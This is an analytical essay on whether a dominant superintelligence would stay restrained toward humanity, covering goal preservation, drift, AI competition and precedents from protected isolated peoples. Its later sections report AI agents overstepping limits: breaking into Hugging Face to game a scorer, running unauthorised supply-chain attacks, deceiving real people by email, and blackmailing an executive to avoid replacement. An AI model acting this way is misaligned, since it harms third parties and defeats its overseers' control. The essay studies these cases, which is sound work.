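If people are safe because of the AI's goals, they stay safe only while it keeps those goals. The usual reason to expect an AI to keep its goals, given by Omohundro and Bostrom and restated in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is that keeping a goal makes it more likely to be achieved.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Once it drops the goal, it no longer has any reason to take those means, so it is not irrational at any point.

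A critic tested this with a hypothetical woman called Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day without pressing it and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knows she needs to press it to finish the job.

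Whether an AI has reason to keep its goal depends largely on which goal it uses to judge the future. Suppose an AI can make ten paperclips a day for two days, or make ten paperclips, switch overnight to wanting cakes, and make ten cakes the next day. If it judges both days by today's goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, both score 20. An AI of the second kind would have no reason to keep its goal and every reason to switch at once to a trivially easy one, as one commenter pointed out in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Southan answered that the paper assumes neither kind of agent and claims only that an AI that abandoned a goal wouldn't be irrational. He allowed that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals.

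As a prediction, the critics' view seems stronger. Developers want AIs that finish long jobs, and an AI that judged each outcome by whatever it wanted at the time would be bad at that. Still, the tendency to keep goals may be modest. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his finding that such desires create biases, including one towards preserving desires, but guarantee nothing. That bias makes an AI likely to keep its goals this year, but it would need to do something more deliberate to keep them for ten thousand years.

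### How an AI could guard against drift

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AIs about as capable as humans could run an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They leave open whether anybody would want such an institution.

Keeping a record of the values is the easy part of making restraint last. If each copy of a file has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority vote reduces the chance of a wrong result to about one in 330,000 with three copies and one in 100 million with five. The copies have to fail independently, so they need to be far enough apart that a single meteor can't destroy them all.

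Error correction doesn't prevent changes that result from the AI working properly. The AI has to keep learning, and learning may gradually change its goals, which is called drift. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with everything else people know. If an AI's values are like that too, new experiences could shift them. New facts can also blur the concepts that a goal depends on. For example, an AI with a rule against interfering with people would have to decide whether the rule covered digital copies of people.

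The remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to store the original AI and restart it whenever a hard question comes up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court. The restarted AI would know nothing about the intervening centuries, so whoever briefed it could sway its answer. To guard against this, the institution would restart several copies, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agreed. It could also reset its working systems often and have versions that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept corrupting the restarted copies, the institution could prevent anyone from hearing that argument. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological development altogether.

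Finnveden and his co-authors are least certain about this part of their case. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. They estimate at least a 20% chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years.

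Other writers are more doubtful. Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea in his argument that this could be the most important century, but admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single power could ever get far enough ahead to impose stable values on everyone. He adds that even if one did, it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. His first objection matters less once a dominant AI exists, and a billion years of restraint would satisfy most people.

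A superintelligence might not even have a fixed goal to preserve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it would have many values, often inconsistent, that different situations would activate, and that this variety helps make intelligence adaptable. Such an AI could treat people very differently after its situation changed, even if its values stayed the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says a superintelligence's stability depends on whether its goals come from outside or from rewards of its own, such as seeking knowledge. An AI with a goal from outside can at least compare its behaviour with the original instruction. One that seeks knowledge will keep moving on to whatever it doesn't know yet, and people who were safe during one line of inquiry might obstruct the next.

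### Preserving indifference

Even if an AI's goals never changed, that stability would protect people only if the goals themselves did. A disinterested AI that cared about pi might store a thousand copies of its goals and check them every year for changes. Its restraint would still depend on circumstances, such as people being harmless and living on land it didn't need, so it could end without any change in the AI's goals. The AI would also treat any copy of itself that had drifted towards kindness as faulty, and repair it.

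An AI that valued restraint for its own sake, such as a night-watchman, would have a reason to use these methods on people's behalf, but it would also preserve any mistakes in how its role was defined.

A natural disaster could wipe people out even if the AI's restraint never lapsed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural events have about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate stayed constant, people would have about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. The AI would have much better odds, because it could run on nuclear power through a volcanic winter that made crops fail everywhere. A disinterested AI would have no reason to share the electricity with people.

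### Five ways the arrangement could change

An AI could reason its way out of a rule about how to treat people. Suppose its builders told it never to interfere with human communities, and after a century of study it concluded that a community whose members all had brain implants was no longer human. A stored copy of the original AI might object, but the argument that convinced the later version might convince the copy too. It is hard to say whether that would be corruption or learning, and the AI might not be able to tell either.

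The AI might also build a successor that lacks its restraint. It would copy the goals it cared about and test the successor thoroughly for them. But if its restraint was only a by-product, for example of an old design's laziness, it would neither plan for it nor test for it. If the AI replaced itself once a year and each replacement had a one-in-1,000 chance of losing its restraint, people would face the constant risk in the table's first column. The yearly risk would fall over time if the AI replaced itself less and less often, or if each generation got better at checking the next.

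Copies can also diverge. Copies in one building can compare notes every second, but a copy near another star has to wait years for an answer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that separated copies could carry an agreed procedure for settling their differences when they met. Forethought, which proposes putting a watchman on every probe, is more pessimistic about the colonists. It describes some serious failures as "a statistical inevitability" among settlements slowly drifting apart across billions of galaxies. Most would happen too far away to matter to anyone on Earth. The worrying case is a copy that left with the same goals, changed over 50,000 years, and returned to take the Sun.

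These three all involve a change in the AI or its descendants, so careful checking could at least reduce them. The other two need no change in the AI.

The Earth could become more useful to a superintelligence over time. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that one of the big reasons people haven't taken cows apart for something better is that they don't yet know how to make anything more useful out of the parts. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal. If they succeed, there may be far fewer cows, even though the cows will have done nothing different. Similarly, an AI that had no use for the kind of rock under Belgium might discover one.

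Scarcity could have the same effect without any discovery. Schmidhuber expects AIs to leave because space has far more resources than Earth, but that reason lasts only while some of those resources are unclaimed. If an AI's energy use started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 44 years. By then, the sunlight reaching Earth would be among the last in the Solar System still unused by the AI. A completely indifferent AI would take that sunlight too, even though it would add very little to its supply.

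Finally, human societies that are left alone tend to grow. At 2% a year, human energy use would be about 400 million times higher after a thousand years, or some 66,000 times the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth would be uninhabitable if people used that much energy on it, so they would have to stop growing or move out to the asteroids, where the AI's factories might already be. They would also know much more than they do now about building a rival system. *AGI and Lock-in* lists what a dominant institution would probably need to prevent: weapons of mass destruction, competitors of similar strength, and anyone leaving its territory to settle unclaimed parts of space. A small, poor humanity would rarely pose any of these threats, but a large and inventive one would pose them much more often, so the AI would have more reason to restrict people's freedom as they used it to grow and invent.

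### When AIs compete

Everything so far assumes that the AI can safely wait. The month's delay that Christiano thought trivial for a lone AI could be disastrous for one of several AIs.

Suppose two equally strong AIs expand until nothing unclaimed is left, and each ends up with a share in proportion to its size. If only one pauses for a month to spare the Earth, its share will be smaller, especially if they are growing fast. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates of the doubling time for robots ranged from days or weeks to about a year.

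| Time to double in size | Final share of the AI that paused |
|---|---|
| One year | 49% |
| One month | 33% |
| One week | 5% |

Without the pause, each AI would have had 50% of all resources. Even with the slowest growth, the AI that paused gives up more than 1% of the total. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would therefore easily spare them if it were alone, but if it had a rival, sparing them would require giving up far more than that. This is why Christiano thought conflict among AIs was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Neither AI would need to be hostile to people, and both might slightly prefer them to live.

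If both did prefer it, they would be better off pausing together. But each would gain by carrying on while the other paused, so each would need to be sure that the other had stopped. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt treats an industrial race as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate effectively. AIs might be much better at coordinating than governments are. MacAskill suggests that two countries could write a treaty into the AIs that run their armies and police, provided that each side could understand the other's AIs well enough to check.

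Agreement between AIs wouldn't necessarily help people, because the AIs could divide up the Solar System without mentioning them. A commenter on Soares's post compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another, and expected that humans would similarly face what looked to them like a single AI, whatever the rivalries behind it.

Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this danger would soon pass, though it could return if distant copies became rivals. Competition would also weaken the effect of restraint over time, even if no AI changed its mind. AIs that held back for people's sake would grow more slowly than the others, and after enough doublings the others would own nearly everything.

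### The zoo hypothesis

Astronomers have had a similar argument about aliens. If intelligent life is common, some of it should be far older than humanity and have had time to reach us, yet nobody has seen any. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that advanced civilisations know about us and have set the Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. If so, we should expect to see no sign of them, because the animals in a perfect zoo would never notice the keepers.

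Two years later, Michael Hart objected in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* that explanations of this kind have to hold for every civilisation at every time. If one civilisation changed its policy for a few thousand years, or one faction broke away, someone would have come to Earth. Hart concluded that there are probably no other advanced civilisations in our galaxy.

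His objection is strong if the civilisations decide independently. Suppose there are a hundred of them and each has a 99% chance of leaving us alone throughout its history. The chance that all of them leave us alone is about 37%. With a thousand civilisations, it is less than one in 20,000.

There are two possible answers to Hart. Every civilisation might have the same motive for restraint, perhaps because all that survive long enough come to value the same things, but this would need an explanation. Or one power might keep the rest away, in which case only that power has to be restrained. The second answer is better, although across large distances the enforcer would have to be nearby, as in the proposal for watchmen on probes.

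None of this is evidence that non-interference has ever happened. An empty galaxy would be just as silent as a well-run zoo.

### Leaving isolated peoples alone

The nearest human precedent is the decision of some governments not to contact peoples who live apart from the rest of the world. Brazil adopted this policy after decades of seeking contact. Its officials left machetes and cooking pots in the forest to draw isolated groups out, and outbreaks of influenza and measles followed. Officials contacted the Panará in 1973, and two years later only 79 of them were left. Most of the others had died of disease.

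In 1987 Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, stopped seeking contact with isolated peoples. Sydney Possuelo, who ran its new department for these groups, had led contact expeditions. The agency would now confirm from a distance that a group existed, close its land to outsiders, and make contact only if the group was in serious danger. It has records of 114 possible groups and has confirmed 28 of them.

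FUNAI enforces the policy with posts on the rivers, patrols, and flights over the forest. The Javari Valley territory alone is about the size of Austria and contains timber, gold and fish that other people want. In 1996 Possuelo made contact with a group of Korubo there because they and their neighbours were killing each other. Politics has weakened the policy too. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, opposed giving Indigenous peoples more land, and in 2020 his government put a former missionary in charge of the department. In 2022 poachers near the Javari Valley murdered Bruno Pereira, who had earlier run the department, and the journalist Dom Phillips.

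Later that year FUNAI found the body of a man who had lived alone in the forest of Rondônia for about 26 years. He had made it clear that he wanted no contact, and the agency had guarded about 80 square kilometres of forest for him. The policy worked for him, but the protection came after settlers had killed the rest of his people.

India's policy on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, has lasted better. Officials visited from the late 1960s with coconuts and other gifts, and in 1991 the islanders took some of them peacefully. India ended the visits later in the 1990s. Elsewhere in the Andaman Islands, contact had reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. The law now forbids anyone to go within a few miles of North Sentinel, and patrols watch the surrounding sea. The 2011 census counted 15 islanders from offshore, and other estimates of the population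 run from about 50 to 200.

The islanders also enforce the policy themselves. They killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006, and in 2018 they killed John Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. India didn't prosecute the islanders. In March 2025 another American landed and left a can of cola and a coconut on the beach. The police arrested him two days later, too late to protect the islanders if he had been carrying measles.

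North Sentinel is small, ringed by reefs, and has little that outsiders want, which probably explains much of the difference from Brazil. Demand for land and resources is the main pressure elsewhere too. In 2025 Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries and reported that nearly two thirds of them faced threats from logging and about 40% from mining. It warned that half could disappear within ten years. Survival International campaigns for stronger protection, so its forecast deserves some caution, but the threats it lists are much the same as those FUNAI deals with.

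A dominant AI would be much better than the governments of Brazil and India at keeping out loggers and missionaries. But those governments adopted their policies because officials cared about the people concerned, and courts, journalists and voters have put pressure on governments that neglected them. A disinterested AI would have no such concern, and nobody could put pressure on it. It would also stand to gain from taking the land it was supposed to protect. And humanity might build a rival system, while isolated peoples pose no threat to the state that surrounds them.

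The policies are also young. Brazil's is 39 years old, and a policy with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a 45% chance of lasting that long. Its chance of lasting a century would be about 13%.

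## What current AI systems show about restraint

No existing AI system has enforcement power over humanity, so there is no example of a dominant AI leaving people alone. The behaviour of current systems does give some idea of whether training produces agents that stay within their assigned tasks, keep their goals, and consider the interests of people who are in the way.

Bad behaviour in current AI agents is stronger evidence about a superintelligence than good behaviour, since an agent may behave well only because people can still correct it. But even bad behaviour is weak evidence, because an agent may overstep out of confusion that a smarter system would avoid.

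### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise, told it to use one particular weakness in its target, and meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt is the Redwood researcher who estimated the death toll from a takeover, and the other two work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

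Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and they were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They sought clues in Hugging Face's files about how the scorer worked, and had no hostility toward the company. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. These counts are rough, because AI agents did the sorting and the investigators had little time to check it.

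The hundreds of agents that attacked a company for information also mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents didn't need the information, because an agent could have got full marks by handing in an answer that the group had worked out on its first night.

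This resembles the danger Soares describes, in which an AI harms people because they have something it can use. It is also some evidence against the hope that limited goals will keep an AI restrained. Passing one test is about as limited as a goal can be, yet 66 of the 100 agents were interested in acquiring shared infrastructure or login credentials more broadly. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so they should count as closer to one piece of evidence than 700.

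Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were very interested in each other. The agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some deliberately risked failing so that others could learn from the result. This fits Schmidhuber's expectation that AIs will be interested mainly in other AIs. He also expects this interest to make people safer, but Hugging Face was in more danger because the agents had found each other. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so their interest in each other may reflect how OpenAI trained them rather than a general fact about minds.

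Some agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed to the group that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent.

Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its instructions but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The case for slight care depends on an AI acting on a weak preference when it has little to gain by ignoring it. These agents stood to gain only a clue about a scorer, yet they usually went ahead despite their scruples. This is only weak evidence against the slight-care view, because breaking into a company's computers is far less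 serious than killing people. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse.

### Tests of whether models keep to a remit

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside them.

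AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block this kind of activity. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the product people can buy would behave. They are more relevant to a dominant AI, because it would have no outside program to block it.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Schwitzgebel wants a superintelligence to seek others' approval before it acts, and the night-watchman proposal has a court to interpret the AI's remit. Both depend on the AI treating an unclear answer as a reason to wait. Punto Informatico's short trade-press article in Italian, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, adds that Astra justified some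 attacks by saying that they weren't dangerous or that nobody had forbidden them.

Other models have overstepped too. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity tests, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a figure of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that more capable models might cheat in ways nobody foresaw or try harder to hide it.

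Later in July, AISI had its own incident while testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters off, conditions that its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used false identities and deceptive emails to get what they wanted, so they targeted people directly and not just computers that held something useful. The researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 independent failures.

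The most reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic, which searched its records after four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. In all four, the testers had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the incidents are poor evidence that it would knowingly attack a real organisation. But Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the others.

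A night-watchman would have to be far more reliable than any of these systems, and good test results would not be enough to show that it was. OpenAI added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the company said this version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber work.

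The developers held one model back and put more safeguards around the next. Both measures are sensible, but they depend on people being stronger than the system. People who want restraint built in beforehand can fairly cite these results, since the models didn't reliably restrain themselves. But the results also cast doubt on whether restraint can be built in, because OpenAI was trying to build a model that stayed within its scope, and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't do so reliably.

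### Holding on to a goal

An agent can also lose its restraint because its goal changes during a long task. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave models a goal at the start of a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them towards a competing one. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some extra software around it, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words), but every model drifted at least somewhat. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text, so an agent that had been buying one kind of share might keep buying it after it should have stopped.

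Newer models do better at this. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same kind of trading simulation and found that recent models largely resisted drift, even under deliberate pressure. But when researchers had them continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many kept going in the same direction. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently. Any dominant AI that builds successors faces a larger version of this danger, because a successor that is sound in itself may still take over its predecessor's mistakes along with its work.

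OpenAI had given each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face its own exercise, but within days many were working mainly for the group. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that ending its run early for an experiment would lose it the chance to pass its exercise. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed that the sacrifice was rational.

This agent believed that its earlier cheating had already ruined its score, so it may have had little left to lose, and its choice doesn't clearly show that it had dropped its goal. Another agent, which had first proposed this kind of experiment, removed its own version minutes before handing in its work because the risk of failing was too high. Both agents weighed their own scores against the group's needs but reached different decisions.

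We can infer little from these results about whether a superintelligence would keep its goals for a thousand years. In such experiments, a language model's goal is a paragraph of instructions, and everything the model reads afterward also influences its behavior. A superintelligence might store its goals more securely, and would have reason to. The experiments still weakly support the worry that restraint can wear away without anyone deciding to abandon it. That gradual loss would be a problem for both built-in restraint and slight care, since each has to last as long as the AI does.

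### How models value people

Whether an AI cares slightly about people depends on what it would give up for them, and researchers have tried to measure this by making models choose. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average score μ and some spread σ around it, and the chance of choosing outcome *A* over outcome *B* is

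Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If *A* is ahead by as much as the square root in the formula, it is about 84%.

Such scores fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller models, which suggests that something like consistent preferences develops as models grow. Some of the preferences were unpleasant. The scores implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to having their values changed.

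Probably no one at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to rank lives by nationality. If the measurements are sound, they support both Christiano's expectation that messy training will leave an AI with some preferences about people and Soares's doubt that people would have picked those preferences.

The measurements may not be sound. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued that results of this kind depend heavily on how researchers put the question, including whether the model may answer that it has no preference. A model that regards two lives as equal but has to name one may lean towards whichever country is described more warmly in its training text, and researchers would then score that leaning as a difference in value. A person forced to choose between two strangers a thousand times would probably produce a pattern too, and would strongly object to having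 it treated as an exchange rate between lives.

Answers to a questionnaire also may not match what a model would do. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how models would treat a person who stood in their way. Each model handled email for a fictional company, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and most of the other models tested also did so at least sometimes. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure doesn't predict how they would ordinarily behave. But it suggests that a polite model can still harm people who threaten something it is trying to protect. A dominant AI would face such a threat whenever people tried to build a rival system.

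In a variant of the experiment, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Help Net Security reports simulation awareness as the main limitation of AISI's tests of Astra. If Astra resembles the older Claude model in this respect, its 29.2% could be too low. It could also be too high if Astra attacked more freely because it thought nobody would be hurt.

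### Fishing a shared lake

The economists' view that self-interest would restrain an AI has also had a modest test. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) had groups of language-model agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes, five agents fish it, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tonnes. They can each take ten tonnes a month forever. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which double to 50, and that isn't enough for everyone to take 15 the next month.

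Most of the models tested fished until the stock collapsed. Even the best kept their resources from collapsing in fewer than 54% of cases. Yet restraint would have given the models more fish in the long run, which is the same reason Olson's settled bandit doesn't take everything.

This is only weak evidence against the economists. The agents shared the lake, so the others could take any fish that one agent left. A dominant AI would not have this problem because it would be the sole owner. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, and some may have misjudged how many fish they could take. The game also gives agents no reason to preserve the fish except to catch more later.

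### Training in a world that doesn't react

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to expect such failures to continue. Developers train a model on fixed text, reward it with a fixed scoring system and test it on fixed questions, none of which change in response to what it does. The paper calls this approach solipsistic because it treats people and other AIs as things to predict rather than as parties who might respond to the model.

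In the usual mathematics of training, the probability that action *a* moves the world from state *s* to state *s*′ is *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*), whatever strategy π the agent follows. Once the agent is in use, others notice its strategy and adapt, so the true probability becomes *P*_π(*s*′|*s*, *a*), which can be quite different. The agent then performs worse than its training results suggested.

A monitoring system trained on past cases to find hidden computers by their electricity use might find 90% of them in tests. Once it is in use, people who want to hide a computer will spread it across a thousand houses, and the system might find only 30%. The more the system relies on electricity use, the sooner people make that clue useless, which is why Trivedi and colleagues call such strategies self-undermining.

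Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a smarter AI would struggle to predict how everyone would adapt, because its arrival would create situations with no precedent in its data, people would respond to its predictions, and the possible combinations of responses would soon become too many to calculate. They add that even if the AI predicted perfectly, people would have no chance to contest its decisions, an objection similar to Sparrow's.

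The examples are mostly of AIs interacting with equals. Competing pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without communicating. In one imagined case, booking systems in San Francisco each do their job, but together they reserve so many tables they don't need that restaurants sit empty while hundreds of people can't get a meal.

A booking system has to live with whatever the restaurants do in response, but a dominant AI could forbid them to respond, or take them over. If it kept the world as unchanging as its training data, its strategies would undermine themselves less, and it would have even less reason to learn to compromise. Trivedi and colleagues say that competition produces cooperation by itself only when identifiable partners deal with each other repeatedly, with reputations and punishments, and nobody could punish a dominant AI. The paper therefore gives some support to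 the view that restraint has to be built in, and some reason to doubt that it would appear by accident. The support is weak, because nobody has trained a powerful model in the way the paper recommends to see whether it behaves better.

The paper gives less support to the idea of a single night-watchman. It considers the objection that one well-aligned system would be easier to make safe than many interacting ones, which can collude, deadlock or race each other. It replies that the single system would still have to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it, even though its training ignored them. If its alignment were subtly wrong, no other system would exist to catch the mistake.

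The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work, respected vetoes (though not always) and invented a way to sign their messages. Their behaviour challenges the view that current training can't produce cooperation at all. Trivedi and colleagues could reply that by cooperation they mean a process in which a whole society, including humans, settles on arrangements its members can live with. The agents apologised to one another for false alarms, but the investigators found none that had tried to warn a human.
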